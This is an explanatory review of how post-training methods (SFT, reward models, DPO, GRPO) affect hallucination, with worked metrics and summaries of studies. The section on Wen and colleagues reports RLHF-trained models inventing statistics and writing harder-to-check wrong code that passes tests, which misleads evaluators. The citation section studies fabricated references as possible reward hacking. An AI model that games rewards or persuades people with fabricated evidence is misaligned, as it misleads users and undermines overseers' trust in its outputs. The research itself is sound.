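# Reducing Hallucination in Language Models with Preference Feedback, Reinforcement Learning and Re-weighted Training Data

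## Hallucination, post-training and how to count errors

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that is not supported by the text or image given to the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives examples such as fabricated court decisions and wrong drug dosages, which models state as confidently as facts. Developers try to reduce hallucination mostly during post-training, the training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They reward accurate answers, train on pairs of better and worse answers, or give some training examples more weight than others.

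Reported hallucination rates fall under these methods, but a lower rate is harder to interpret. The model may be right more often, or it may decline more questions, make fewer claims, or state the same claims less confidently. Telling these apart requires clearly defined terms, a few formulas and careful counting.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

Researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Work on summarization then adopted it for any phrase that the source document does not support, whether or not the phrase is true. Once models began to answer questions with no document attached, the usual meaning became a statement that is wrong about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and shows how a statement can be a hallucination in one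 of the last two senses but not the other. For example, a model given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street might be asked where he lives and reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in an article is supported by the article but wrong about the world.

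The evidence needed to check for hallucination depends on which sense is meant. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations and the summary says the company beat them, the article alone is enough to show the error. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature, the checker has to look up the winner, who was Jon Fosse. For models that describe images, the checker compares the description with the image, and a typical hallucination is an object that is not there.

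The common labels for this distinction are unreliable because papers define them differently, so it is safer to ask what the checker compared the claim with. In earlier surveys, according to Liu and colleagues, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source, while an "extrinsic" one cannot be confirmed from the source but may still be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality.

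Liu and colleagues turn that question into a definition. An evaluation must specify a reference for what is true, which part of that reference the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. It then splits the answer into atomic claims (single checkable statements), and a verifier, the program or model that decides whether a claim is correct, marks each one true, false or unknown. An answer hallucinates if any of its claims is false. Without those choices, a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning, and a model can become more faithful to documents while getting worse on facts about the world. They also ask that claim extraction preserve the important distinction between "X is true" and "X is likely true".

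Their proposed definition of hallucination is in some tension with their formal test. They want the word to cover only errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and not cases where training has taught a model to sound sure while it is uncertain. But the test counts any false claim as a hallucination, whatever its cause. The two kinds of false claim look the same in the model's output, so the broader definition is more practical for counting errors.

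What training can fix still depends on the cause of the error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add one fact that rules one of them out. They tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. The models made many wrong choices even when they could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. In those cases, a model could get the answer right without learning any new facts. When the model lacks the fact, training has to supply it or teach the model to abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know".

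### Pretraining, and why it leaves errors behind

Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the training text. The loss has no term for whether a sentence is true.

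Some hallucinations simply copy errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would appear even if every training sentence were true. Their proof converts writing into classifying. Take a test set in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this set: label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible errors. If that classifier does badly, the model must also write errors:

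$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\cdot(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model's output lands above the threshold and how often the training text does. Cross-entropy training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss further.

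Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. A learner cannot infer an unseen birthday from any pattern, so the classifier does little better than chance on unseen people. In a stylised setting, this implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Capital cities cause few such errors because they appear repeatedly.

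The bound covers models that keep $\delta$ small, and post-training does not have to. As the authors point out, a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, replying "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It is also a very poor model of ordinary text. (Small $\delta$ is a kind of calibration, but it concerns how often the model produces certain strings. Whether answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time is a separate matter.)

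### The losses used in post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts $x_i$ with example answers $y_i$ and train the model, written $\pi_\theta$, to imitate them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t})$$

The weight $w_i$ is normally 1 for every example. Re-weighting means choosing other values, so that an example with weight 0 drops out and one with weight 2 counts double. Re-weighting is static if developers set the weights once, and dynamic if they recompute them as the model changes. They can also re-weight pairs of answers or single tokens. As in pretraining, the loss contains no term for truth. If an example answer states a fact that the model has no basis for, learning to state it still lowers the loss.

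Imitation needs a good answer to copy. Preference feedback needs only a judgement, by a person or another model, of which of two answers is better. Developers can use such judgements to train a reward model $r$, which scores single answers. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

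Reinforcement learning then samples answers from the model in training and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These samples are on-policy data, unlike answers written by people or other models. A common objective is to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is partly meant to limit reward hacking, where a model scores well on the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a reward model that gives high scores to detailed, well-organised answers will also give high scores to fabrications written that way.

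Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The objective just described has a known solution: the best model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, up to a normalising factor. Solve that for the reward and you get $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

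$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer is under the model being trained than under its reference copy. If $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answer's log-ratio is $+2$ and the rejected answer's is $-3$, then the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. This is down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the model and its reference copy are identical.

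The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster, so making a false answer less likely does not guarantee that the model will give the true one. The content of the pairs matters even more. DPO trains for accuracy when a true answer is preferred to a false one, for abstention when "I don't know" is preferred to a false answer, and for tone when a hedged falsehood is preferred to an unhedged one.

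Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that works from several answers to the same question. The trainer samples $G$ answers, a verifier or reward model gives each a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with limits on the size of each step. An answer therefore counts as good or bad only relative to the model's other answers. The effect on an abstention depends on its reward, which is usually zero.

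### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues state that some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key. Every possible key gives 1 point to some response that is not an abstention, and there are finitely many responses, so at least one of them has a positive chance of scoring. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

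The authors then looked at ten benchmarks from widely used leaderboards and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention may score only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors may score 5 or 6.

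The argument is mathematically close to trivial, and the authors describe their own proof that way, but it is unclear how much of the hallucination in real models it explains. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, explains that evaluations have their effect through developers, who pick data, methods and finished models by their headline accuracy. The survey of benchmarks shows that this incentive is widespread, but it does not measure how strongly developers respond to it.

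Grading affects the model more directly when the grade is also the training reward. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to one question, and two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of $+1.73$, and the five wrong answers and the abstention all get $-0.58$, so the update discourages abstaining as much as it discourages each wrong answer. If none of the eight is right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from a question on which it should learn to abstain. Giving abstentions a higher reward than wrong answers changes these advantages, but it also creates an incentive to abstain too often.

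### One thousand questions

Counting properly means keeping three outcomes apart. SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, does this. In the scheme of OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a prompted ChatGPT classifier compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". With $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong ones and $A$ abstentions on $N$ questions:

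- accuracy is $R/N$;
- error rate is $W/N$;
- abstention rate is $A/N$;
- coverage, the share of questions answered, is $(R+W)/N$;
- selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, is $W/(R+W)$.

"Hallucination rate" can mean either of the two ratios with $W$ in the numerator. OpenAI uses it for the error rate, which divides by all questions. Dividing by answered questions instead gives a higher number for the same replies whenever the model abstains. The reference answers also contain mistakes. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA is in error, so small differences between rates close to zero mean little.

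A hypothetical model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and 500 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 100. Four training methods each produce a new version of this model.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 400 | 500 | 100 | 40% | 50% | 90% | 55.6% |
| Selective abstention | 400 | 200 | 400 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 33.3% |
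| More right answers | 550 | 350 | 100 | 55% | 35% | 90% | 38.9% |
| Heavy abstention | 250 | 100 | 650 | 25% | 10% | 35% | 28.6% |
| Cautious wording | 400 | 500 | 100 | 40% | 50% | 90% | 55.6% |

Heavy abstention has the lowest selective risk and cuts the error rate the most, by four fifths, but it also answers 150 fewer questions correctly than the starting model. A paper that reported only selective risk or only the error rate could present it as the clear winner. The version with more right answers is the only one that gives users more correct information, yet it has the highest selective risk of the three versions whose answers changed. Accuracy alone ranks those three in the opposite order and cannot distinguish selective abstention from no improvement.

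Which version is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it can't be judged from any single column. If each error loses one point, the version with selective abstention and the version with more right answers both score 200, while the version with heavy abstention scores 150. The penalty should be higher for a dosage calculator than for a trivia game.

Random abstention is a useful baseline. If the starting model withheld 550 of its 900 answers at random, about 156 right answers and 194 wrong ones would remain. Its error rate would drop from 50% to 19%, but its selective risk would stay at 55.6%. Abstaining can therefore lower the error rate even when a model can't tell which answers are doubtful, but lowering selective risk by abstaining requires some ability to pick out wrong answers. The heavily abstaining model has some of that ability, since only 27% of the net answers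 it gave up were right, compared with 44% of all the starting model's answers. However, it still loses many right answers.

### What a falling hallucination rate can mean

The best case is that wrong answers become right, as in the version that gains 150 correct answers, but totals do not prove that this happened. Selective abstention could have replaced 300 wrong answers with abstentions and left everything else unchanged. It could also have corrected 100 errors, abstained on 200 other errors, and started to abstain on 100 questions it used to get right. Both cases give totals of 400/200/400, so distinguishing them requires comparing answers to the same questions before and after training.

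Turning wrong answers into abstentions helps anyone who would have believed them, but the model still lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Liu and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose picture of a page omits the submit button. A well-calibrated agent avoids a false claim by reporting that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form still isn't sent. Abstaining is the best possible result on a question nobody could answer, but a correct answer is better when the model could have given one with better training or a search tool.

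Abstention usually removes some right answers along with the errors. When Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, both errors and right answers fell across the models. The interesting quantity is the number of right answers lost for each error removed. In the example, selective abstention removes 300 wrong answers with no net loss of right ones, while heavy abstention removes 400 wrong answers but loses 150 right ones.

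In long answers, a model can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Suppose a biography contains 20 atomic claims, 14 true and 6 false, and after training the model writes only 8, 7 true and 1 false. The share of false claims drops from 30% to 12.5%, but the number of true claims also halves. If the verifier counts any answer with at least one false claim as a hallucination, both biographies fail, and the model's surest way to pass is to write a few sentences it is unlikely to get wrong. Hallucination rates for long answers should therefore be reported with the number of true claims.

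Finally, the reported hallucination rate can fall when only the wording of the answers changes. The cautious version in the table gives the same answers as the starting model, but puts "I'm not certain, but" in front of 300 of the 500 wrong ones and 240 of the 400 right ones. OpenAI defines a hallucination as a case where "a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Under a strict reading of "confidently", the hedged errors no longer count, and the reported rate drops from 50% to 20%. The hedge doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears on 60% of each.

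Hedging would help if models hedged mostly on their wrong answers. Testing this requires a confidence score for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three sources: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, a confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The three can disagree, and users see only the last two. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Fifty tokens at 98% each give 36%. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

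Given a confidence $\hat p_i$ and a grade $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each of $n$ answers, the two standard measures are the expected calibration error and the Brier score:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\big|\qquad\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better for both.

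Suppose the starting model attaches 90% confidence to each of its 900 answers, of which 44.4% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.456 and its Brier score is 0.454. If it is retrained to say 45% every time, the calibration error falls to 0.006 and the Brier score to 0.247. The model is now almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so a user can't tell which ones to trust. Suppose instead that it says 80% on 400 answers, of which 320 are right, and 16% on the other 500, of which 80 are right. The calibration error is then zero, barely lower than 0.006, but the Brier score drops to 0.146 because the model is more confident on the answers that are more likely to be right. A user who ignored every answer marked 16% would reduce the selective risk from 55.6% to 20%, but would lose 80 right answers.

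## What ordinary preference feedback rewards

People who give preference feedback often choose between answers without looking anything up, so errors they miss don't count against an answer. Length, detail, a confident tone and a list of sources all count in its favour, whether or not its content is true. Training on these judgements can therefore teach a model to sound right without being right more often, though the evidence for this is mixed.

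### How a rater's impression becomes a model's habit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers want the first, correctness, which experts with unlimited time could establish at great expense. They can usually collect only the second, the judgment of someone with a few minutes to spare. They train on the third, an inexpensive approximation of that judgment, typically a reward model's score.

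Both steps introduce errors. Hurried raters miss subtle mistakes, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns these biases because its loss only requires the chosen answer to score higher, whatever the reason for the choice. Work on FLAME, a training method aimed at factual accuracy, found that standard rewards favour longer answers.

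Reinforcement learning can then turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters who see two otherwise equal answers pick the one with a citation 70% of the time. The reward-model loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of that choice, $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. If the same raters pick a true answer over an equally polished false one only 60% of the time, the gap for truth is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the two effects add up, a false answer with a citation scores 0.44 higher than a true answer without one.

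The optimal model scales each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so when $\beta=0.1$, a citation multiplies an answer's odds by about 4,800. A model that initially cited a source in 1% of its answers would end up citing one in about 98%. These percentages are invented, and real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Being true also multiplies an answer's odds, by about 58, but this only helps where the model can produce the true answer, whereas a model that lacks the fact can still add a citation.

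### InstructGPT and GPT-4

In the best-known early result, however, models trained with human feedback hallucinated less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built on GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

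Feedback may have helped on such tasks because the rater has the source text and can spot fabrications, but the paper does not test that explanation. It also compares against the pretrained GPT-3, so the drop from 41% to 21% combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference feedback.

Gains on facts about the world were smaller. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the trained models gave true and informative answers slightly more often than GPT-3, except for one version of the smallest model, which did slightly worse. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the trained models tended to give true but uninformative replies, so that part of the improvement came from declining to answer.

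The instructions to raters also mattered. The researchers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They also told raters to reward epistemic humility, which they suspect made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Preference feedback pushes a model towards whatever raters approve of, which can be doubt as well as confidence.

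Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which documented how RLHF affected that model's calibration. They add that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also checked the public reports for nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outsiders therefore can't tell from those reports whether current post-training still has this effect.

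### Better at convincing, no better at the task

Wen and colleagues measured whether people believed a model's answers as well as whether the answers were correct. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, with each question cut down to two answer options. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had to choose an option and argue for it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on example arguments, then ran reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Then 35 evaluators, who had the passage and three minutes per question, decided which option was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

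The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model and ten students who had ten minutes per program. A program earned the training reward by passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code. This task used no learned reward model.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
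|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions does not explain the increase.

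The model fabricated evidence even before reinforcement learning, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model could start by defending one option and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent. On a question about open-access publishing, it backed a wrong answer with invented statistics presented as quotations, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". In the programming task, its wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

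When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the models were small, the evaluators had limited time, and the question-answering task required a choice between two options, so the model could not abstain. The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead models to mislead people, but not how often this happens in products whose developers use more careful raters.

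### Reward models and stated confidence

Arguments differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a reward model responds to. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, and compared two copies of each answer that differed only in an attached confidence score. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10, and the other had a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. A model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as a reward, showed the same bias.

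Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm. For each prompt it uses the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$, each with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,h)-r(x,y^+,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^-,l)-r(x,y^-,h)\big)$$

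The first term teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers, and the second to favour low confidence on rejected ones. The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward $\hat r$ for what is left, and adjusts it:

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards, and $w$ is 2. If an answer scores one point above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. If it scores one point below, the signs flip.

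On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had an expected calibration error of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. But the confidence scores did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C. Most of the improvement seems to come from bringing overall confidence closer to overall accuracy, which does little to help a user decide which answers to trust.

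Adding the PPO-M terms to the DPO loss gave a more useful result. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its calibration error was 0.418 after ordinary DPO and 0.189 with the added terms. The probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.72, and accuracy rose from 57% to 62%. Part of the gain came from extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs lowered the calibration error to 0.346.

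The paper also claims that ordinary PPO leaves models worse calibrated than supervised fine-tuning does, but its figures only partly support this. For the Llama model, PPO lowered calibration error in most comparisons, often because accuracy rose. For Mistral, the changes were mostly small and in both directions. The bias in the reward models is clearer than its effect on the trained models.

Both corrections reward confidence in a preferred or high-scoring answer, whether or not it is true. A persuasive falsehood that raters liked would therefore earn a reward for being stated with certainty.

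### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

Citations are a good test case because they make an answer look well supported, and raters seldom look them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered hypotheses and an analysis plan before querying any model. The study uses 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third are about well-known sources, a third about real but rarely cited ones, and a third about things for which no source exists.

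Twelve open checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training) answered every question with each of four prompts: a neutral prompt, one that asked for at least two citations, one that said admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The checkpoints came from three model families: Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each family included a pretrained base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO and the final release. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints: a second post-trained version of the base model behind the larger Tülu 3, and a base model and a post-trained model from a fourth family, Qwen2.5.

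The 43,200 answers from the first twelve checkpoints contained 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and as honest if it had no citations. The plan was to accept every citation that the databases appeared to confirm, but a hand check of 20 such citations found only 12 correct. Naboulsi therefore had 6,852 of them reviewed again and reports results with and without the correction.

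| Rate of answers with a fabricated citation | Twelve checkpoints | Fifteen checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely cited sources, base model to final stage | 4.8% to 56.7% | 8.1% to 44.8% |
| Base models, neutral prompt to request for citations | 9.0% to 0.8% | 11.9% to 10.1% |
| Post-trained models, neutral prompt to request for citations | 34.2% to 73.7% | 35.2% to 74.9% |
| Gap between those two changes | 47.8 points | 41.5 points |
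| The same gap without the correction | 33.5 points | 28.9 points |

All these rates are estimates from a statistical model. The rise from 4.8% to 56.7% applies only to questions about rarely cited sources, though the paper's abstract presents it as if it held for all questions. Fabrication also rose steeply on the other questions.

The low starting point reflects how rarely base models cite anything, rather than honesty. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release. When asked for citations, the three original base models fabricated less, but the Qwen2.5 base model's fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi has no explanation for this difference.

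Longer answers have more room for citations, so the fourth prompt, which asked for length, served as a control. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of answers when asked for length and in 73.8% when asked for citations, a gap of 28.4 points (12.6 without the correction). Part of the remaining effect comes from the number of citations. Holding that number fixed reduces the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28 on fifteen checkpoints. This adjustment is hard to interpret because asking for citations produces more of them, and a single fake one marks the whole answer as fabricated.

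Naboulsi tested whether a reward that doesn't check citations would favour these answers. He trained a simple scoring model on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, but not on whether the citations existed. Trained on Tülu 3 answers and tested on OLMo 2, the model scored the post-trained answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance, so the scores depended almost entirely on quantity. No developer used this scoring model to train anything, so the result shows what a reward that counts citations would favour but doesn't establish how actual reward models behave.

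A further experiment tested whether the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model contain signs of fabrication. A classifier that had learned to separate general true and false statements using these activations did no better than chance on citations. One trained on citations scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance. The activations therefore carry information that could help detect fake citations, but this does not show that the model represents them as fake. Naboulsi had planned to run the main test on a 70-billion-parameter model but lacked the computing budget.

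The study's central prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if fabrication is a response to incentives, it should rise most on questions about obscure sources, where a real reference exists but the model has probably not memorised it. Across twelve checkpoints, fabrication did not rise measurably more steeply on these questions than on questions about well-known sources, but that design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size the plan specified. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction. These results count against the idea that training teaches models to fabricate selectively where the incentive is strongest, but they do not rule out a general habit of citing.

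Imitation of example answers seems to account for more of the fabrication than preference feedback does. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after DPO, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. The final stage added nothing. DPO did raise the number of citations per answer by more than half in all three families, which fits a preference for answers that look well sourced.

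Instruction-following could explain the effect of the prompt without any reward hacking, because post-trained models are better at doing what users ask. A model that complies with a request for two sources, and has no way to look any up, will invent some when it can't recall real ones. The length control rules out verbosity as the whole explanation, but it can't distinguish instruction-following from a learned tendency to include citations.

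The absolute rates are also uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The language model that reviewed citations became more likely to call them fabricated partway through the study, although tests found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The study tested no closed models, so the figures do not apply to the leading commercial systems.

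The study's main limitation is that it compares finished checkpoints and never changes a reward during training. Showing that the reward causes fabrication would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, such as one that checks whether cited works exist and one that doesn't. Naboulsi's own answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is therefore "possibly, but not proven".

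## Preference pairs that favour the more accurate answer

Developers can have a program estimate how accurate each answer is, instead of asking raters which they prefer, and treat the more accurate one as the chosen answer in a preference pair. They then run DPO as usual. The results depend heavily on how the program scores accuracy and on who or what wrote the answers. Even the more accurate answer in a pair often contains errors, and ordinary DPO reinforces those too.

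### Scoring answers without human raters

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They take a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft" and sample several answers from the model. A program scores each answer for truthfulness. They then pair up all the answers to each prompt, label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen, and drop ties. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs, so the 296 biography prompts used for training yield up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels. They fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, then run DPO on the pairs. Scoring happens only during training, so the finished model answers without a fact-checker.

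They tried two ways of scoring answers. Both start by using GPT-3.5 to split an answer into atomic claims. The first then uses FactScore, an existing tool in which a small language model checks each claim against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.

The second method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in the original answer into a question, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model answers it 20 times. The program groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 15 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.75. The original answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. The questions have to be precise, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split its answers between "cello" and "basketball" even though it knows his instrument.

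Self-consistency can't detect an error that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong birthplace in 19 of 20 samples, that claim scores 0.95, while a true claim that appears in only 12 of 20 scores 0.6. DPO would then train the model towards the false claim. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and that four representative error-detection methods all handled them poorly. A second problem is that Tian and colleagues define the score as the size of the largest group, whether or not that group matches the original claim. A biography with a wrong birth year can therefore score well on that claim if the model usually gives the right year when asked.

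Checking against Wikipedia avoids both problems, but only if the subject has a good article and the checking model reads it correctly. For summaries, the source document can serve as the reference. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies the same combination of automatic scores and DPO to that task.

Tian and colleagues tested both methods on biographies of 59 people and questions about 50 medical conditions, none of which appeared in training. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer, counted with FactScore.

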